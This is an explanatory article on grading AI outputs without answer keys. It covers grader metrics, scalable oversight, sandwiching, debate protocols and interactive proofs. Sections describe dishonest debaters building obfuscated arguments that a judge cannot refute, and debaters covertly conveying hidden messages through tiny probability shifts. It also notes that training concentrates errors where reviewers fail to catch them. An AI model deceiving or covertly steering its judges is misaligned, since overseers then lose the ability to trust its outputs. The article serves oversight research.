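# Grading AI outputs without ground truth answers

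## Grading with and without an answer key

In AI research, grading means deciding whether an AI system's output is acceptable. Developers grade outputs to compare systems and to train new ones. The grader, which research papers often call a "judge", may be a person, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) or an ordinary program. The easiest case is reference-based grading, in which the grader compares the output with a reference, a known correct or acceptable answer, much as a teacher marks a test from an answer key. In reference-free grading, the grader has only the task and the output. Much of the work that people hope to give capable AI systems has no answer key, so it matters how well a grader without one can find the errors that a key would reveal.

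Both kinds of grading aim to match the ground truth, which is whether an output is in fact correct, however anyone establishes it. A reference is someone's record of the ground truth, and it can be wrong.

### One answer graded four ways

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a language model that was asked "Who sings the theme song for the show Half & Half?" and wrongly answered "Erica Campbell". How easily a grader can detect this error depends on the information the grader has.

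Given just the two-word answer, a grader can confirm only that it looks like a person's name. In a longer output, a grader can notice clumsy language or a passage that contradicts an earlier one. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), a survey of automatic grading methods, treats grading from the output alone mainly as a way to assess qualities such as fluency.

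A grader that also sees the question can check that the answer is the right type. In this case, the question asks for a singer and the answer names a person. To check whether it is the right person, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. The models that graded without outside help accepted the wrong name.

A grader with access to a source can look up the answer. Badshah and colleagues let their grader search the web, where it found pages that credit Melonie Daniels, and it rejected the answer. If the grader has a reference that reads "Melonie Daniels", it can reject the answer because the two names differ, without any knowledge of television.

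### Source and reference

A source is material that an output has to respect, such as an article, a set of retrieved passages or a company policy. A reference is an example of an acceptable output. The two are easy to confuse because a grader can consult both alongside the output, but a source usually comes with the task, while someone has to produce a reference specially.

Ito and colleagues list what the input contains for each common task, which varies widely. In summarisation the input is the document, and in translation it is the original text. A grader of summaries who has only the task and the output therefore has all the evidence needed to check whether the summary is faithful. In open question answering, the input may be a single sentence that contains almost no evidence about the answer. Papers describe both situations as reference-free, but a good result when the input contains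 the evidence is little evidence that a grader will do well when it doesn't. In story writing, the output has to contain things that the premise does not, and comparing the two can't settle whether those additions are good.

A grader of translations needs the source text even when a reference translation is available. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) separates fluency, which a reader can judge from the translation alone, from adequacy, which is whether the translation keeps the meaning of the original. Its example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," where the proposal may be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the human translator who wrote the reference chose Mohan, a grader who sees only the reference will mark down a translation that keeps the ambiguity, even though that translation is more faithful to the source.

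A grader given both the original input and a reference answer may not use both. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, an automatic score that takes the original text, its translation and a reference translation. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the original or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German into English, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 when the original was wrong, and to 0.43 when the reference was wrong. Across the language pairs, replacing the reference lowered the score more than ten times as much on average as replacing the original, so COMET in effect scores resemblance to the reference.

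Checking an output against a source also establishes less than checking it against a reference answer, because an output can be supported by the source and still be wrong. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies from retrieved passages. Human raters and a language model, GPT-5.4, scored its answers from 0 to 2, and the model was given the same passages as the chatbot. For groundedness, meaning support in the passages, the average score was 1.63 from the humans and 1.67 from the model. For correctness, the averages were 1.24 and 1.44. Agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness. These results come from a single run of one small chatbot, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. Still, the humans rated the answers higher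 for groundedness than for correctness, which is what one would expect if a passage can be genuine and still leave out what the student needed to know.

### Why references run out

The most obvious reason to grade without an answer key is the time and money it takes to write and verify reference answers. Ito and colleagues point out that many tasks need several references because the same information can be expressed in many ways. Long answers are even harder to grade this way. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), who assembled expert-checked solutions in fields such as medicine and coding for *FindTheFlaws*, note that accurately labeling errors in long reasoning takes a lot of time and money.

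Reference answers can be incomplete, even for short factual questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines how answers to such questions are graded. Graders that rely on references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references omit, such as an answer that is less specific than the recorded one. Graders without a reference make the opposite error and give credit to wrong answers.

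The hardest tasks have no answer key. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, observe that exam-style tests grade against answers their authors already knew, which research problems by definition lack. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a test from 500 questions that had gone unanswered on the Stack Exchange websites for at least two years. The issue became practical in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three for errors within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). There was no list of correct solutions for checking the rest.

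Mathematics has a partial substitute for an answer key. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and Yao and colleagues count a problem as solved only if two independent Lean checkers accept the proof. The formal statement must also match the original problem, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem does not solve it, so they had two AI reviewers examine each statement. Of the 12,151 open problems in their collection, 93% are mathematical but only 16% come with a Lean statement. Other tests avoid proofs by choosing problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a counterexample. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that most open problems instead call for a proof of a general statement. When such a proof is written in ordinary prose, somebody has to read it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026),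 which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Expert review also has limits, because experts specialise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks too broad for any one specialist. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to name the correct diagnosis but be sure that it is not a heart condition. Labels that only rule out an option can still be used to estimate how often a system is right.

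On some tasks, human judgement is itself misleading. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy otherwise. Fuzziness alone is not much of a problem, since people can recognise a bus in a picture even though nobody can define exactly what makes a picture contain one. The problem is with the fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, on which people assessing the output make systematic errors. Their main examples come from safety research, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more advanced model. A human-written reference answer for such a task would contain the same errors.

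### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot easily do or check alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Proposed methods include critics, which are models that write down specific flaws in an answer, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

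Much of this work concerns training, where a grader's mistakes do more harm than in a test. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored high. In a test, a grader that accepts wrong answers gives a misleading score, but in training it rewards those answers, so the model produces more of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to gather where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, because training has removed the errors that reviewers do catch.

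### How to measure a grader

Suppose a grader reads 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. It accepts 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, here 0.95. Its false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 0.60. Its accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are right, here 760 plus 80 out of 1,000, or 84%. That is only four percentage points better than a grader that accepts every answer without reading it, which would score 80%.

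Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so here it is (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.675. Accepting every answer scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and so does tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy also doesn't change with the mix of correct and wrong answers. In a harder batch, with only 200 correct answers out of 1,000, the same grader would accept 190 correct answers and 480 wrong ones. Its accuracy would drop to 51%, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.675. Its acceptances would be less reliable, however, because about 72% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 14% in the original batch.

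Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a reason to prefer this measure when the purpose is to compare models. Let *x* be the true share of correct answers from a model, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *f* its false acceptance rate. The share that the grader accepts is

*y* = *s* · *x* + *f* · (1 − *x*).

The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*), which is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the two always rank graders in the same order. For the grader above, J is 0.35. A model that is right 80% of the time appears to score 88%, and one that is right 70% of the time appears to score 84.5%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points. The formula assumes that the grader has the same *s* and *f* for both models. If the grader is more lenient with one of them, the measured order can be reversed.

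Collot and colleagues also report a real choice between two graders that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first grader missed 20 violations and had an accuracy of 85%. The second missed 36 but had an accuracy of 90%, because it raised fewer false alarms. The first grader had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A program that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 92%, higher than either grader.

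Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, so the two rates need to be reported separately when a wrong acceptance is much more harmful than a wrong rejection.

### Hiding the truth from the grader

All these measures require someone to know which answers are correct. Most experiments on reference-free grading therefore use tasks where the researchers have an answer key that the grader doesn't see. The grader reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict, which the researchers then check against the key.

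Nie and colleagues couldn't score graders on their 500 unsolved questions because those had no known answers. They instead used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, and withheld the answers from the graders. Only about 13% of the 500 exam answers they tested were correct. When asked simply whether an answer was right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, accepted 91% of the correct answers. The published figures imply that it also accepted 89% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.51.

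More elaborate procedures did better, though their accuracy overstates how well they worked. The highest accuracy in the study, 85.4%, came from a procedure in which two models had to approve an answer unanimously after several rounds of checks. Only 13% of all the answers were correct, so rejecting every one would have scored 87%. The procedure was still useful, because 40% of the answers it accepted were correct, which would save an expert reviewer a good deal of reading. However, it also rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

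Sandwiching is a version of the design in which the grader is a person who knows less than the model. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The model is placed between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then judge whether the group succeeded. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without medical training trying, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The experts serve as the answer key, and the non-experts stand in for everyone who will later have to supervise a system that no expert can check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, with a non-expert user who wants a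 piece of software but cannot fully specify it or verify the result.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial that used existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept them from reading the stories in full. They could talk to a chatbot that was often wrong.

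| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, so even an unreliable assistant helped them to judge. The trial was small, with only four people's results counted per task after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. It was also easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Even so, the chatbot's confident falsehoods could still mislead them. When the researchers pooled the participants' votes, 19% of the MMLU answers that the group gave with the highest possible confidence were wrong.

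## What theory says a grader can and cannot detect

A grader can miss an error because it lacks the ability to find it, or because nothing in its input reveals it. Greater ability can help only in the first case.

### The information limit

Whether an output is acceptable depends on a set of facts, including any source the output has to respect, and a grader usually has access to only some of them. Suppose the same output should be accepted under one possible state of the facts and rejected under another, but the grader's input is identical in both cases. The grader cannot treat the two cases differently, so its verdict must be wrong in one of them.

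*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) illustrates this with a real answer. Someone asked a system how much it costs on average to build a second floor onto a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to give a figure. That reply would have been correct if the passages had contained nothing about cost, but one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but caught the error when it also had the passages.

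A grader that guesses still has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. The grader accepts the reply with the same probability *r* in both cases, so it is right with probability *r* when the reply is correct and 1 − *r* when the reply is wrong.

The argument also shows that a grader can do without facts that never change a verdict. A grader of answers about building costs, for example, needs the price range but not a paragraph on planning permission. Let *h*(*w*) be the part of the facts that reaches the grader. Kumar and colleagues call *h* adequate if *h*(*w*) = *h*(*w*′) only when *a*(*y*, *w*) = *a*(*y*, *w*′) for every output *y*. If *h* has removed a distinction that matters, no later processing can restore it, a principle known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

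This argument has a limit, because a language model's training also gives it some unreliable information about *w*. That can help with a question about who sang a television theme song, but it helps much less with the house extension, where a grader might know what a second floor usually costs but not whether the three passages mentioned it. Strictly, the grader's input includes everything it knows, so nobody can list in advance which cases it can't tell apart. Kumar and colleagues found that without the source, more expensive graders did little better than cheap ones, but they note that three graders with similar scores do not establish an upper limit on performance.

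### Where the evidence of an error lies

What a grader needs in order to detect an error depends on where the evidence of the error lies.

| Location of the evidence | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the output | An invoice lists items at $40 and $50 and a total of $100 | Careful reading |
| Between the input and the output | A summary reverses the finding of the article | The complete input, including the source |
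| Outside both, but known to the grader | An essay dates the Battle of Waterloo to 1813 | Correct knowledge of the date |
| Outside both, and unknown to the grader | A report gives a false reading from an instrument that the grader cannot inspect | New evidence |

A check for internal consistency finds only errors whose evidence is inside the output. Kumar and colleagues took a grader that had no access to the source and added a program that looked for contradictions within each answer. The grader then found 30% of the marked errors, down from 65%, although it also raised fewer false alarms. The answers were internally consistent and contradicted only the source.

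The same error can belong in different rows for different graders, because a historian knows the date of Waterloo and another reader may not. Adding a source to the input or giving the grader a search tool turns some errors that require outside knowledge to detect into ones the grader can find by comparing the output with the input. A grader that relies on its own knowledge can also get the facts wrong and reject a correct answer.

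A grader cannot detect an error by inspection when the evidence for it lies outside both the input and the grader's knowledge. The report with the false instrument reading would look the same if the reading were true. A grader may still reject the report, by luck or because similar reports are often wrong, without having found the error. Reading more carefully or asking a second grader with the same knowledge does not help. To detect the error, someone has to repeat the measurement or find another record of it.

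### Checking and solving

Even when the grader has all the evidence, finding an error takes work. On many tasks it takes much less work than producing a correct answer, which is one reason to hope that a weak grader can supervise a strong system.

Satisfiability problems show the difference clearly. A formula consists of clauses about variables that are either true or false, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Here is one with three clauses:

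- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

Suppose a system proposes that A, B and C are all true. This satisfies the first two clauses but not the last, which requires B or C to be false, so the proposal is wrong. Changing B to false would fix it. Three variables have only eight possible combinations, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰. On the hardest formulas, the number of steps every known method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Checking a proposal is still easy, taking at most 1,200 lookups for a formula with 400 clauses of three variables each.

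Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, treats a task as easy if it can be done in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are easy to solve, and NP contains those for which a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check. With a perfect grader, one could in principle solve any problem by trying possible outputs until the grader accepted one, but the search might never finish in practice.

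A critic makes checking easier still. If one clause out of 400 fails, a grader that picks a clause at random has a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. If a critic names the failed clause, the grader can confirm the failure with only three lookups, so it doesn't have to trust the critic.

Rejecting an answer takes less evidence than accepting one. If a system proposes values that are meant to satisfy a formula with 400 clauses, one failed clause proves the values wrong, but the grader must check all 400 to accept them. Values that satisfy every clause prove that the formula has a solution. If the system instead answers that no solution exists and gives no argument, the grader has nothing to check. One working combination would refute that answer, but failing to find one after trying a million of the 10³⁰ possible combinations is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

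Most outputs are not complete proofs, so finding no flaw in one does not show that it is correct. Suppose that half of all answers to some question are wrong, and that a reviewer finds a real flaw in 30% of the wrong ones and never raises a false alarm. Any answer the reviewer flags is then certainly wrong, but when the reviewer finds no flaw, the chance that the answer is wrong falls only from 50% to 41%. Outside this example, even a real flaw may not show that an answer is wrong, because an argument with a bad step can still reach a true conclusion.

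### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using competition to make AI systems point out each other's flaws. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of objections and replies, not a full comparison of destinations. If both sides argue as well as possible, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the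 others they could have taken.

The debate proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They also prove what debate can achieve under ideal conditions and give an example of how it works.

Suppose Alice states how many primes there are in some range, and Bob may challenge her. After each challenge, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her previous claim, so if that claim is false, at least one of the new counts is also false. Bob challenges a false one, and the process repeats. If Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six, the exchange might go as follows.

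| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 alone | 1 | 0 |

At the end, the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 10³⁰, would need only 100 splits. The judge must be able to add, subtract and test one number for primality. If Alice's original count is correct, she can answer every challenge truthfully and win.

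The general result concerns questions that have the form of a game. Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's procedure for deciding who has won. A system that presents a solution *x* without an opponent can establish that "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which corresponds to NP. With an opponent, the statement becomes "there is an *x* such that for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

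This theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power. The judge may be far weaker, but must run the polynomial-time procedure *H* without error. In the prime-counting example, Bob must know which half of Alice's count is false, and working that out takes enormous computing power for a range of 10³⁰ numbers.

It is less clear how the theorem carries over to human judges. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to a single inference that the judge can check without understanding its terms, but Irving and colleagues are uneasy about whether this would work with real people. A judge may also hold on to a false belief no matter what a debater argues against it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal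 (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

Debate also cannot supply facts that nobody can show to the judge. As Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. They can show the judge part of a long document or a large image, as long as they cannot fake that part.

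### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration, slightly adapted here, concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but its factors are extremely hard to find. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A dishonest debater who wants to show that RSA-2048 is prime can therefore pick a number *X* below the square root and make two claims, that there is no prime factor up to *X* and that there is none between *X* and the square root. The honest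 debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the honest debater eventually has to find the factor exactly.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. But they built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The method is to find a claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, argue for the claim, and repeat.

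Researchers could not find a way for a debate judge to tell a long, dishonest argument with a hidden flaw from an honest one. Honest arguments can also be long, and one wrong step can ruin them too. In both cases, one debater says the chance of a flaw is small enough to ignore, and the other disagrees. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks a random step will find it correct 999 times out of 1,000.

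Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if the conclusion were wrong. This requires the argument to be short, or its conclusion to hold unless many steps are wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time can therefore establish only answers in the complexity class MA, which have a proof of manageable length that a checker using random choices can verify. This is much weaker than the PSPACE result, and it leaves out much expert knowledge, because an expert can be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to break the reasons into steps that a layperson can check.

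### Writing out every step

One response is to require debaters to state every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing time than the task itself takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

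Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the task as a computation with *T* steps, some of which consult human judgement. They first assume that people always give the same answer to the same question, and prove that the number of human judgements the judge needs then does not grow with *T*. The debaters' running time grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the judge's grows only with log *T* and the length of a single question.

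They then allow human answers to vary. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The first debater must predict how people would judge each study, for instance that three quarters would find a clear flaw. If the second debater disputes the prediction, the judge asks human raters. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to the prediction.

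The theorem for varying answers needs a further condition, because many small errors in the predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. If the probabilities of the human answers change by at most *ε*, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K* · *ε*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², not with the length of the argument, so the method saves effort only when *K* is small. Under these conditions, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority result of repeated debates makes this more reliable.

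A fixed number of judgements can still be large. In the published protocol with *K* = 1, the judge draws about 20 million samples for a disputed human judgement. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than they need to be, and the computer-checked version uses different ones, but the theorem doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

The judge must therefore be able to assess one disputed step, and people must in principle be able to check the whole argument given enough time. The theorem also treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, so if most people misjudge the flaw in a study, the protocol reproduces their mistake. The paper leaves open how far the result extends to human judgements that are sometimes wrong.

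*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation made up of logic gates, each of which combines two true-or-false values into one, Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate where she has made a mistake. The judge must be able to check that gate, and needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits to do so if there are *s* gates. For about a million gates, that is 20 bits to identify the gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs.

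More generally, they prove that debate can settle a problem with a judge who reads on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the size of the input, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing a fixed piece of extra information for each input size. The debaters have unlimited computing power, as in the original debate theorem, so the result reduces how much the judge must read but doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

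### Putting probabilities on claims

The main attraction of the original debate is that the debaters can go straight to the point in dispute, and writing out a complete argument gives that up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps this feature by changing the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

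Bob no longer has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In the factoring example, he could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of about one half. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably show that his probabilities are wrong. If neither side can locate an error, Bob wins and the argument fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Alice can win if she divides her claim into parts she can solve and her argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to hers, even if the argument is unstable. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft. The error came from how that draft defined stability.

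The stability requirement makes the protocol reject some correct arguments. If every efficient way of dividing a true claim is unstable, Alice cannot win with that claim, because the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from a false one of the same kind. The paper defends this as the safer error and considers it natural to distrust an argument whose conclusion depends on very precise values of uncertain judgements. The requirement can be hard to meet for mathematical proofs, where one false step among hundreds may invalidate the result.

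The judge still has to settle the narrow claim at the end of the debate. In one proposed example, a recursive debate concerns a large change to a software project. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value, the change's author defends the function by citing a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the project uses a different version of the library. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole change but must be able to find out which version is installed.

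### Honest debaters who steer the judge

These results all concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else the judge may learn during a debate. A debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe might choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The bridge is unsafe and all the evidence may be accurate, but the judge also forms a view about maintenance, which the debate was not supposed to address.

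Holland and colleagues study this in the 2023 protocol, where one debater reports a probability at every step. The judge has to tolerate small discrepancies because it estimates probabilities from samples. That debater can therefore shift each report by a small amount Δ, upwards to signal one hidden message and downwards to signal another. If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150*K*, the shifts have almost no effect on the chance of winning. The information they carry grows in proportion to Δ² · *T* until the message is fully revealed.

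To limit the problem, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge the average deviation over the last *W* steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift, so this test can detect shifts about √*W* times smaller, or about ten times smaller with a window of 100 steps. They prove that an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge must be able to check a whole window of steps instead of only one.

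These theorems measure the information in the record of the debate, but they don't show that a human judge would notice or believe it. The effect may also be slow to appear. With *K* = 1, the permitted shift is less than 1/2,400 per step, so conveying a single yes-or-no message would take on the order of millions of steps. The bridge example relies on the choice of evidence, which may give a debater much more freedom, but the theorems don't cover that case.

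### Interactive proof with a single model

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which has to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a single untrusted model can convince a judge instead. Research on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, has strong results of this kind for fully specified computations. Those methods do not carry over directly to computations that consult human judgement, because no formula describes how people will answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

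One special case is an *ε*-robust computation, whose result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the human answers change. Any lie that affects the result must change more than that fraction of the answers, so checking a random sample is likely to expose it. In one version, which assumes that the model has limited computing power, the judge needs on the order of 1/*ε* human judgements. For *ε* = 1%, that is a hundred, up to a constant factor. The judge must get correct answers to the sampled questions and run the verification procedure without error. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer.

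Their other special case replaces the human with a source of answers that follows a simple algebraic formula, a polynomial of low degree. The judge then needs to consult that source only once. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

In these protocols, people supply judgements and a program does the verifying. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a single model directly and may make mistakes. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements in advance, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then checks a random selection against the original records and rejects the schedule if any check fails.

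Passed checks provide much weaker evidence. If the list has *J* requirements and at least one fails, a random check passes with probability at most 1 − 1/*J*, whatever the model outputs. With 100 requirements, it takes 299 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, while checking every requirement once takes only 100.

Random checks are more useful when a single error affects many of them. Freivalds' check tests whether a matrix *C* is the product of two others, *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes much less computation than multiplying *A* by *B*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, wherever the error is, so a wrong product passes five independent checks at most about 3% of the time.

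Zhang and colleagues extend the calculation to people who make mistakes. Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs it correctly. Each check then passes a false claim with probability at most

1 − *c* · (1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.9, this is 0.55, so the reviewer needs six passed checks instead of five to keep false acceptances below 5%. A true claim must also pass all six, and even if the model always answers adequately, the theorem guarantees only a 53% (0.9⁶) chance of acceptance. Adding checks reduces false acceptances but gives the reviewer more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

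Both guarantees require that the person can do each small check with known reliability, and that someone has shown the checks expose false claims often enough. The schedule meets the second condition because the organiser has a complete list of requirements. If the organiser left one out, no random check would test it.

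## Experiments that take away the answer key or the source

A grader whose input lacks the evidence for an error can catch it only through its own knowledge or by luck. Because language models know a great deal, the effect of missing evidence on grading has to be measured. A direct way to do this is to give the same grader the same outputs and change only the other material it receives.

### Taking away the answer key

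In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to show the effect on her accounts for 2023. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 by then, so the accounts also need an accrued expense of $4,875. A response that entered only the $3,000 would be wrong but would read just as smoothly.

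The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and collected answers from six models to all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 responses received three human verdicts, and a response with any error counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear majority verdict and had five of the models grade the rest, leaving out the sixth because it could not keep to the required format. Each model graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference.

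The graders had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers knew which ones each grader could not answer. This table shows how well each grader agreed with the human verdicts on the questions it could not answer, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement).

| Grader | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
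| Phi 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a human reference, none of the five did much better than chance. The margins of error run up to 0.14, so the differences between the first two columns mean little, but the gap between them and the third column is far larger. The human reference raised GPT-4o's agreement only from 0.46 to 0.59 on the questions it had answered correctly.

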